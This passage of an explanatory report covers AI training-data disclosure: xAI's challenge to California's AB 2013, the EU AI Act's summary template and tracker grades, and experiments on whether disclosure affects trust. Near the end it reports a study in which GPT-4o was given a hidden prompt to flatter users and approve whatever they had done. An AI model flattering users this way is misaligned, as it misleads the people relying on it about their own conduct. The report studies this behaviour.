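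Under Bernal's reasoning, the disclosures AB 2013 requires are factual. A developer has to state when it collected its data and whether it paid for the data, and can do so without deciding what counts as racism. Bernal saw nothing political in a consumer's wish to know such facts about a product.

The same distinction limits what a state can require about bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts, because a law that made companies assess their own possible biases would be harder to defend. The share of each language in a corpus would probably count as a fact. A judgment about whether the corpus is unfair to a group would be much more like the reports in *X Corp.* California could make the summaries more useful by requiring more numbers, but asking companies directly about bias might put the law at risk.

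Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, the more demanding of the two tests for commercial speech. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have suited *Zauderer*, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he rejected xAI's argument that the information would be of no value to consumers, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that none of them could use it.

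Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim but had not shown that it was likely to. He noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and that further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use for important decisions or that the law requires more than necessary.

xAI has a point about what consumers most need. It argues that tests of the finished model tell them more than a description of its data, and cites its own model cards, which include tests for political bias. The case of dialect prejudice supports this, although xAI's own cards have not always covered bias. Tests also show only the biases that someone has thought to test for, while a good description of the data can suggest where else to look.

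### The vagueness claim

A law can be unconstitutional if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that the company cannot know whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also pointed out that one part of the law refers to data used to train a system and another to data used in its development, which may include much more data.

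Bernal answered that the list of topics makes the meaning of "high-level summary" clear enough, and that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. He thought the difference between training and development data needed more evidence. xAI had also asked whether it must describe the data behind systems it licenses from other companies, but it had not claimed to license any. He found that xAI was unlikely to win on vagueness, based on the evidence so far.

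xAI's most reasonable complaint is about length. California could address it by publishing guidance or a standard form, as the EU has done.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued in May that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had relied on speculation that the state might later prove something better. California replied in July that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases or limitations might come from. Bernal had found no aim of correcting bias in the law, but the chance to learn about bias had now become part of the state's defence.

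Several groups filed briefs in support of California. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A group of AI researchers and two organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, MLex reports in *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

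The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because the law's list of topics is open-ended, and the same reasoning could support a much longer list. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

The duty to publish remains in force during the appeal, and Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, but the test the court chooses could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny, companies could use the decision against SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which concern the safety of advanced models.

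### Criticism of the summaries

Even if California wins, the summaries will still be vague. Orr likens them to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater", in which companies make a show of disclosure without becoming more accountable. He doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much, because a list of what is in a dataset does not explain why the developer chose it.

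Orr gives the example of the crawlers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use to collect web pages. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research on crawling has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. Such a bias arises before the dataset exists, and the developer could still truthfully describe the dataset as public internet data. Orr also argues that documents written afterwards make a long series of improvised decisions look orderly, so readers cannot see which ones could have been challenged.

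AB 2013 does require developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. But xAI told the court that it could not tell whether it had to reveal how it values each dataset or could simply write that the data makes its models more effective. If the state accepts the more general answer, Orr's criticism holds in practice.

Defenders of the law see the summaries as a start. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supports California in the appeal, calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". Transparency is worth requiring, as Hattingh points out, because some risks become clear only after information is public, as when scientists discover that an ingredient on a product's label is toxic. But the summaries have to be specific, just as the label has to name the ingredient. If researchers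 found a bias in one supplier's data, they could not work out which models had learned from it using summaries that mentioned only data from partners.

California could raise the minimum level of detail by requiring companies to name their main sources or give the share of each language. If the state never objects to OpenAI's summary, other developers will have little reason to write a more detailed one. A stricter requirement would be more vulnerable to a trade-secret challenge, because a detailed summary is more likely to contain a real trade secret, but it would also be easier to defend as useful to consumers.

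## The EU's public summaries of training data

The European Union's law on training data, unlike California's, provides a standard form and a regulator that can fine developers who fail to complete it. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty applies to free and open models as well as commercial ones. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, published the form in July 2025. For at least seven months, researchers could find no completed forms from the largest developers, and those that have appeared since mostly describe the data in general terms.

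### The template field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and instructions for filling it in. Developers must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training.

| Field | What the developer must state | What it could show about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | The model's name, its release date and any model it builds on | Which other model's biases it may have inherited |
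| Types and sizes of data | Text, images, audio or video, with one of three size ranges and the kinds of content for each | Whether the text includes, for example, news or social media, but not how much |
| Languages and other characteristics | Languages, especially the EU's official ones; regional or demographic features if the developer has the information | Missing languages and regions |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | A good deal, if researchers can search the dataset |
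| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Almost nothing |
| Other private data | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description | Little |
| Scraped sites | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Which sites supplied the most material |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from | Whose conversations may have shaped the answers |
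| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Whose biases may have passed into the model |
| Other data, such as human ratings | A description in the developer's own words | Who the raters were, if the developer chooses to include it |
| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs from data mining and removes illegal content | Very little |

The size ranges are wide. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so a corpus could grow a thousandfold and stay within it.

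The summary's field on public datasets could reveal the most. If a developer links to an open dataset, researchers can search it for state-controlled media, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. But a developer must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 300 billion tokens could go unnamed.

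The list of domain names covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. The Commission counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web text from there has to name the archive but not the websites in it. Small companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

It is also unclear how to work out the top 10%. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, notes that the percentage could apply to each type of data separately or to all of them together, and that developers don't know how to measure the size of the content. If a single list covered all types and ranked sites by file size, video sites could easily crowd out the sites that supplied the text. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, criticises this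 wording. Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a stricter draft that asked for a separate list for each type of data, weighted to show how much each site contributed.

A company that adapts another company's model usually has to describe only the data it added. A reader also needs the original model's summary, which may not exist yet if that model came out before August 2025.

For anyone looking for bias, the most serious gap is in the section on processing. The instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which include quality filters. A developer could therefore complete the section without mentioning a filter like the one that cut the share of African American English in C4. The template doesn't cover system prompts either, so Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources would not have appeared in it.

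### Non-discrimination and trade secrets in the notice

The Commission gives non-discrimination as one reason for the summaries, after copyright and data protection, though its explanatory notice does not use the word "bias". It expects companies that build products on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data is and to take countermeasures where necessary. For example, a firm that makes screening software for Polish employers could read that a model was trained mostly on English data and test it more thoroughly in Polish. The Commission also wants researchers to be able to assess the risks and harms associated with the data.

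The field for regional or demographic features would best serve this purpose, but it is one of the weakest. Developers have to describe these features only when the information is "readily available" and it is relevant and practicable to do so. The rule therefore favours companies that have never measured whose writing is in their corpus, because they can leave the features out.

Trade secrets explain much of what the form omits. The AI Act requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and the Commission decided how much detail to require for each kind of source. It requires very little about licensed data because the copyright owners already know about the contracts they signed. That reason is sensible for copyright, but it leaves readers unable to find out from the summary whether a chatbot learned about politics from one newspaper group or from ten.

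The notice also states that developers need not reveal the exact mix of their sources or precisely how they curate their data. Developers have a fair claim to this protection, but the Commission could still have asked for the rounded share of data in each main language.

### Dates, fines and the first requests for information

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may omit information they cannot recover with reasonable effort, as long as they state and justify the gap. Open Future pointed out that the late deadline covered the models that dominated the market in 2025, and worried that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to gain time.

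A developer that further trains a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The fine for breaking the rules is up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether the developer used a particular book or article.

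In the year before it gained enforcement powers, the Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office expects companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. The Office also asked developers of the most advanced models about their extra duties on systemic risk.

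None of these topics is specific to training data, though the summary is one of the documents a developer should have ready. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker at Trinity College Dublin, cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the Office is investigating whether developers are complying with the duty to publish summaries. No fine over a summary seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

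### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

The tracker grew out of a study by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer names its crawler and whether a link works. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Each question also has a weight, and the percentage for a section is

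100 × Σ(*w* × *s*) / Σ*w*

where *s* is the score for a question and *w* its weight. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the minor one would get about 4%.

Each summary receives one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand it. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an A+ requires at least 95%, a B+ at least 80%, a C at least 50% and a D at least 25%.

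In January 2026, the team looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. It found four from smaller developers. It also graded a document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, because its layout resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
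| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft answered a question about its training data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft may not have meant the document as its official summary, so the F grade is less damning than it looks.

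*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the workload, but OpenAI or Google might disclose something new by listing their data, whereas a small open project that has already released its data would not.

### The tracker in December 2026

Many more summaries appeared after enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count in early August. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, and it listed 46 models whose summaries it could not find. In August it had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but it has since found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

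Of the 46 missing summaries, fourteen are for Google models and six are for Anthropic models. Four are for IBM's Granite models and two are for Writer's models, although IBM and Writer had the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. A company can evidently disclose a lot about its data without publishing it in the form the EU requires. The lab calls its list preliminary, and some of the summaries may not be missing, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same data and some are hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the model documentation.

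The next table gives six models' December scores from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The last two columns show transparency scores for individual sections.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Scraped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 90% (A) | 97% (A+) | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus v1.5 | 86% (B+) | 96% (A+) | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66% (C+) | 47% (D+) | 46% | 73% |
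| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% (C+) | 53% (C) | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58% (C) | 49% (D+) | 41% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43% (D+) | 41% (D+) | 54% | 0% |

The overall grades hide large differences. DeepSeek has the lowest transparency grade in this group, but it did better than the three American companies on public datasets. All six models scored at least 90% for transparency on processing. The template does not cover the filters that matter most for bias, so these scores do not show that the developers have explained their filters.

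### What two summaries let a reader infer

To show how a high grade differs from a low one, the table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus v1.5, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| | Apertus v1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
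| Languages | More than 1,000, in proportion to the web text in each | "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", plus EU and other languages |
| Regions | No general description, but some datasets are regional, such as Swiss court cases | Broad geographic coverage, as an aim |
| Demographic groups | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large public datasets | 18, with names and links | Common Crawl |
| Scraped sites | "Yes", without details | Kinds of site, such as patent databases and "region-specific portals" |
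| Synthetic data | "Yes", without details | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models it does not name |
| Filters | Method and training data of the filter for toxic text | Filtering "for quality and safety" |

A reader can infer from the Apertus summary that rare languages are present but have little text, because the amounts follow what is available on the web. The summary does not give any language's share, but anyone with the technical skill can follow the links and count. Readers cannot do the same for OpenAI, which describes the EU's languages as having "substantial representation". That could mean that Polish makes up 3% of the text or 0.3%.

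The Apertus summary also gives researchers several places to look for bias. Apertus's image data includes 12 million pictures selected from LAION, so the audits of LAION's collections are relevant. The institute removed toxic documents with a classifier and links to the classifier's training data. A researcher could build a similar classifier and test whether it rejects more text in African American English than in standard English. When the institute published the summary, it had yet to release some of the code for version 1.5.

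Another of the institute's choices could also create bias. It removed pages from websites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected years before they opted out. This respects the owners' wishes, but many large Western news sites have opted out while state-controlled media generally haven't, so the rule could increase the share of state-controlled text in the remaining news. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for Apertus, but readers can raise the question because the institute disclosed the rule.

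According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6 Astra was trained on Common Crawl, the source of CulturaX. Its training data therefore very probably included some of the official wording from Chinese state-controlled media that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The amount is unclear because OpenAI does not give the share of Chinese text, the version of Common Crawl or the effect of its filters.

The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI gives categories, such as patent databases, legal resources and community sites, which could be from any country and lean in any political direction. OpenAI also dates its crawled material from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain who collected the earliest pages. Its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra received identical scores in every section, which suggests that a reader would learn little from them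 about how the data changed between the two models.

OpenAI discloses more about synthetic data than the Swiss institute, which ticked "yes" and added nothing. OpenAI names three of its own models and explains that it generates extra data for languages and subjects where little exists. A Kashubian or Maltese speaker could conclude that some of GPT-6 Astra's training data in their language may have come from another AI model.

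### The developers' replies

Few developers have answered the criticism in detail. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and that Mistral did not reply. The researchers also wrote to the four developers whose summaries they had graded. Only the Apertus team had responded by the time of the paper, and it accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account.

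Companies could defend their vague answers with the Commission's own words. The notice describes the list of domains as "in a summarised narrative form", and a paragraph about kinds of websites arguably fits that description. But in the template, the Commission tells developers to list domain names and gives "example.com" as a model. In its *General FAQ*, it also promises copyright owners a list of the top 10% of domains. The stricter reading is therefore the better one, though a company could reasonably complain that the Commission has described the same duty in two ways. In August, the lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, so all of them would have failed to comply under the stricter reading.

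In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future suggests that companies delayed publishing their summaries because there was no penalty yet and each was waiting for another to go first. The timing fits this explanation, since many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* adds that the Commission had already signalled it was willing to impose fines. But the companies also needed time to interpret an unclear form, and the timing does not show which reason mattered more.

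### How far to rely on the grades

The assessors openly favour more disclosure. Mozilla paid for the study, and Gahntz leads AI policy work at the Mozilla Foundation, which had campaigned for a stricter template and got only part of what it wanted. The lab has accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". A company might suspect the assessors of marking ambiguous answers harshly. But they disclose the funding and publish every question and weight, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the grades.

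Some of the assessors' choices make the grades stricter than the law. They treat optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. A developer could answer everything the law requires and still lose points, so a low grade does not prove a breach. One researcher scored each of the first five summaries and a second checked the result, which catches mistakes but is less reliable than having two people score separately. The assessors also assume that an answer is true unless something in the summary contradicts it.

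A summary can also score higher by disclosing less. The summary for Apertus v1.5 got 80% for transparency and 100% for usefulness on scraped data, with "yes" ticked and the details left out. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got 73% and 24% on the same section, although OpenAI names its crawler and describes how it behaves. This is probably because the assessors exclude questions they consider inapplicable from the calculation, and they treated the details missing from the Apertus summary as inapplicable.

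The weights reflect the assessors' priorities. In the section on scraped data, the four questions about the list of domains carry 100 of the 566 available points, while the questions on whether the developer describes the geography, languages and demographics of the scraped content carry 39 together. Even the first Apertus summary, with its A and A+, did not state which EU languages the data covered. In its notes on *Apertus*, the lab classifies this as a low-severity problem, but for someone worried about how a model treats Maltese or Latvian, it would be one of the most important omissions in the document.

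These weaknesses affect the exact grades more than the main finding. Anyone who reads the two summaries can see that the Swiss institute names its large public datasets, while OpenAI names one archive and no websites.

### A form designed for copyright owners

The assessors' priorities largely follow the purpose of the summary under the AI Act, which is to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to enforce their rights. Both parts of the section on processing concern material that the developer may have had no right to use. A photographer or publisher mainly needs to know whether a developer took their work, and the name of a dataset or website can be enough to start a complaint.

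A reader concerned with bias cannot learn from such a name how much of the data came from a particular group, country or political camp, or how much of that data the filters removed. Open Future makes this objection about gender, arguing that a researcher cannot tell from a general description whether a developer filtered its data to balance the representation of women and men.

The summary for Bria 3.2, for example, is much more useful for checking copyright than for checking bias. Bria AI trained this image generator only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information, and by December the summary had an A+ for usefulness. A photographer can learn from it that Bria paid for its pictures, but an advertising agency that wants to know whether the model will draw every manager as a white man cannot find out whose faces are in them.

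Developers can add such information voluntarily, because nearly every section of the template has a box for further comments. SpeakLeash used one to explain that the data for its Bielik model came largely from Polish and EU law and administration, and included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. Bielik's summary got a C+ for usefulness, but it is more definite about Kashubian than OpenAI's summary is.

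## Experiments on whether disclosure changes trust

Supporters of disclosure rules often assume that publishing information will earn the public's trust. Irwin presented California's law as a way to build consumer confidence, and Vought's memorandum has "increasing public trust" in its title. Cheng Chen, a communication researcher now at Oregon State University, and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State have tested this assumption in several experiments by showing people the data behind an AI system that reads facial expressions. Most people who saw racially skewed data did not notice the skew, and signs of good data raised some kinds of trust even when the system visibly failed on Black faces.

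### Labelling quality and trust

For *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), Chen and Sundar recruited 430 people to try a website called Emotion Reader. They told participants that its AI had been trained on nearly 10,000 photographs of faces, which volunteers had labelled as happy, sad and so on. The site actually used no AI, and the researchers had prepared the results themselves.

Each participant saw a sample of labelled photographs and rated how credible the training data was. About half of the participants saw only correct labels, and the rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong. A third of the participants then saw no results from the system. Another third saw it classify two white and two Black faces correctly, and the last third saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

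The researchers measured three kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on its output.

People who saw accurate labels rated the data 3.15 points more credible than people who saw faulty ones. Each extra point of credibility went with 0.63 points more behavioural trust. Accurate labels therefore raised behavioural trust by about two points (3.15 × 0.63) through credibility. The table gives this effect for each kind of trust, depending on what people saw the system do. The ranges cover four groups that differed in who appeared to have labelled the photographs. The apparent labeller made no significant difference.

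| Kind of trust | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.35 to 1.76 | 0.66 to 0.87 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Affective | 1.60 to 2.09 | 1.29 to 1.69 | 1.08 to 1.40 |
| Behavioural | 2.32 to 3.02 | 1.78 to 2.32 | 1.39 to 1.81 |

Visible bias removed the effect on cognitive trust. After seeing the system misread both Black faces, people rated its competence at about 3.6 out of 7, however credible they had found the data. Accurate labels still made people feel closer to the biased system and more willing to act on its judgements. These effects appeared smaller than with the unbiased system, but the differences were not statistically significant.

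Good data can therefore make people more willing to rely on a system after they have seen it fail one group. However, average behavioural trust was 3.06, below the middle of the scale, so "more trust" often meant less distrust. The participants also saw only two mistakes and, as Chen and Sundar point out, may have taken them for a one-off. The questions that remained in the cognitive scale were all negatively worded, which could partly explain why its results differed from those of the other two.

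It is sensible to distrust a system if half of its training labels are wrong. Chen and Sundar worry that people may trust a system because it discloses something, without examining what it discloses. Yet they also advise designers to "tout the credibility of the labeled data" in the interface. A company could follow that advice with a biased product, and their results suggest that users would trust the product more.

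### Signs of racial diversity

Chen and Sundar's next study, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), had 597 participants. Each participant learned that the faces in the training data were racially diverse, that the people who labelled the faces were racially diverse, both, or neither. The system then performed with or without racial bias, and asked some users for feedback. According to the 2023 paper, the information about diversity came in a model card that people saw before using the system.

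Both kinds of diversity led people to expect a fairer system and to trust it more. They seem to have assumed, as a mental shortcut, that a system built from a representative group would treat everyone well. According to the 2023 paper, people who expected fairness could trust the system more even after it had shown bias, which agrees with the results on labelling. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* quotes Chen as saying that inviting feedback did not significantly change behavioural trust in the biased system. When the system was unbiased, inviting feedback made people less inclined to use it, especially white users.

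Judging a system by the diversity of its training data is a reasonable shortcut, since diverse data is often better. But it can mislead people even when the information disclosed is true. Suppose half the faces in a dataset are white and half are Black, but all the white faces are happy and all the Black faces are sad. A model card could truthfully describe the dataset as racially balanced, yet a system trained on it would learn to associate race with mood.

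### Skewed data that most people did not notice

Chen, Eunchae Jang and Sundar ran three experiments, with 769 people in total, to test whether people would notice this kind of skew. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports the experiments, and Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes them. In the first, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and sad. The third compared five sets of training data: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the third experiment.

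The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most reported no bias. Participants generally noticed bias only when the system made more mistakes with one group. Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice a problem in the data, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Sundar was surprised that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face".

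The question does not distinguish people who overlooked the pattern from those who saw it but did not realise that it would affect the system. Both are problems for disclosure, but a clearer chart might help the first group, while the second would need an explanation of why the pattern matters.

Not everyone considered the data fair, either. In Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024), Chen says users rated the set of happy white and unhappy Black faces just as biased as a balanced one. Some people may therefore distrust all training data, which is no more useful than trusting all of it.

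The format of the information probably matters too. Chen and Sundar cite a study by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of the training data helped users identify biases. If the developer has counted the faces, a written statement that 90% of the sad ones are Black might work better than showing users the faces themselves.

### From facial expressions to foundation models

A system that sorts faces into happy and sad differs a good deal from a chatbot. Chen and Sundar say that their method of displaying labels suits only systems that learn from labelled examples, and works best with images and labels that nobody disputes. The ratings that developers use in post-training are a kind of label, but people disagree about, for example, which of two answers on the minimum wage is better, so a sample of these ratings would not look obviously right or wrong.

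Skew is also harder to see in text than in photographs. Fewer than one in 50 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match the wording of state-controlled media, so a reader could easily look at 50 random documents without finding one that matches. If most people miss a pattern in a small set of photographs, they will probably miss this one in text too.

Participants in the experiments could see the system fail because the researchers showed them Black and white faces side by side. Chatbot users rarely get such a comparison, so they often lack the evidence that lowered cognitive trust in the 2023 study. But people use chatbots for months and may learn from experience, while the 2023 experiment took about ten minutes.

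Two later studies used image generators, which are closer to foundation models. In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (2026), Guo, Luo and colleagues had 437 American adults read an essay in August 2024 about either gender bias in generative AI or generative AI in general. They then chose two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer, and asked a mock image generator for four pictures of each. Some got only men, and others got equal numbers of men and women. On average, neither the essay nor the biased pictures changed trust. People may not have seen eight pictures of men as a mistake, the way they would if a system called a happy face sad.

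The effect varied between participants. Among people whose friends and colleagues strongly approved of AI, the all-male pictures lowered trust by 0.45 points on a five-point scale in those who had read the general essay, but had no significant effect on those who had read about gender bias. Perhaps the essay on gender bias had prepared readers for the biased pictures, so the pictures did not disappoint them. Guo and colleagues recommend openness about bias partly because it can support trust, but a warning that makes people accept biased output calmly has drawbacks as well as benefits. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

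Chen and Sundar conducted a study with 344 participants of software that warned users of a generative tool about possible bias in their requests and suggested other wording (Penn State, *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems*, 2026). The coaching made people more aware of bias than they were without it, and they felt better able to match their trust to the system's quality. That feeling is weaker evidence than a test of whether they trusted the right images. The coaching also annoyed people, for example by objecting to a request for "a cute toad".

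### Telling people outright about a bias

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) describes how people judge a system from clues. Their judgement is accurate only if relevant clues are available and people notice and use them. In the experiments with skewed faces, the clue was available but most people missed it. A developer can avoid that problem by stating the bias plainly, though readers still have to act on the statement.

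In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender directly for some participants, while for others it used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant.

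Each participant judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and judged ten more. The disclosure explained that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. The researchers measured fairness as

share of women approved / share of men approved

which for the model alone was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The disclosure also stated the rule of thumb in American discrimination law that this ratio should be at least 0.8.

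The disclosure alone did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was or how fairly they decided. When the bias was direct, some people may already have noticed it. When it was indirect, through universities, people recognised the unfairness more often if they were also told which universities were linked with women, but their decisions still did not become significantly fairer.

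Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had influenced the model. Without a disclosure, the charts led people to approve fewer women, which made decisions less fair. People seem to have treated the charts as reasons to agree with the model. When a disclosure followed the charts, decisions in the university version became fairer again. People who saw both the charts and a disclosure recognised the bias more often than people who saw neither, but their decisions were no fairer. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

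The groups were small, with 45 to 69 people each. Everyone received a disclosure before the second set of applicants, so practice may explain some of the changes. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a sentence about bias in a model card would be enough to correct a loan officer's decisions.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with 616 people. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples into healthy and diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI assistant helped with the first 60 pictures and made systematic errors. Participants then sorted 25 more pictures without the assistant, and the researchers checked whether they repeated its errors.

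A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased made people less likely to pick up the assistant's bias. People also followed the assistant's mistakes less when they read that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they read that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A developer might therefore make readers more careful by reporting that its chatbot failed 6% of tests for even-handedness, rather than that it passed 94%.

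In the third experiment, people with the biased assistant made more errors than people who worked alone, even after a warning.

People could check the answer in only one of the two tasks, which may explain the results. They could see whether a picture had more dark cells than light ones, but they couldn't tell from an applicant's profile whether she would repay a loan. Disclosure seems to help most when people can verify the answer themselves, but users often turn to a chatbot because they have no way to check it.

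### Warnings on chatbots

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a hidden system prompt that told it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a systematic bias that users may not notice, though it differs from prejudice against a group. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with the chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the conversation.

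In this experiment, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on trust, although *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI could deepen their trust.

A second banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. This banner lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 means that about 57% of people who saw the banner trusted the chatbot's morals less than the average person who saw none, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

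The banner did not reliably change how sure people were that they were in the right in their conflict, or how willing they were to apologise. A third banner, which added that such flattery harms relationships, did no better. The experiment cannot rule out a very small benefit, but it shows that people can trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by its slant. Xinhua's claims might likewise influence readers who have been warned that it is state-controlled media, though nobody in this experiment discussed politics.

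*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), by Zhou, Tu and colleagues, tested something closer to a short model card. The researchers showed most of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some dealt with risks in general and others with health, and some also explained why the risks arise. The rest of the participants saw only a standard disclaimer. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations about health.

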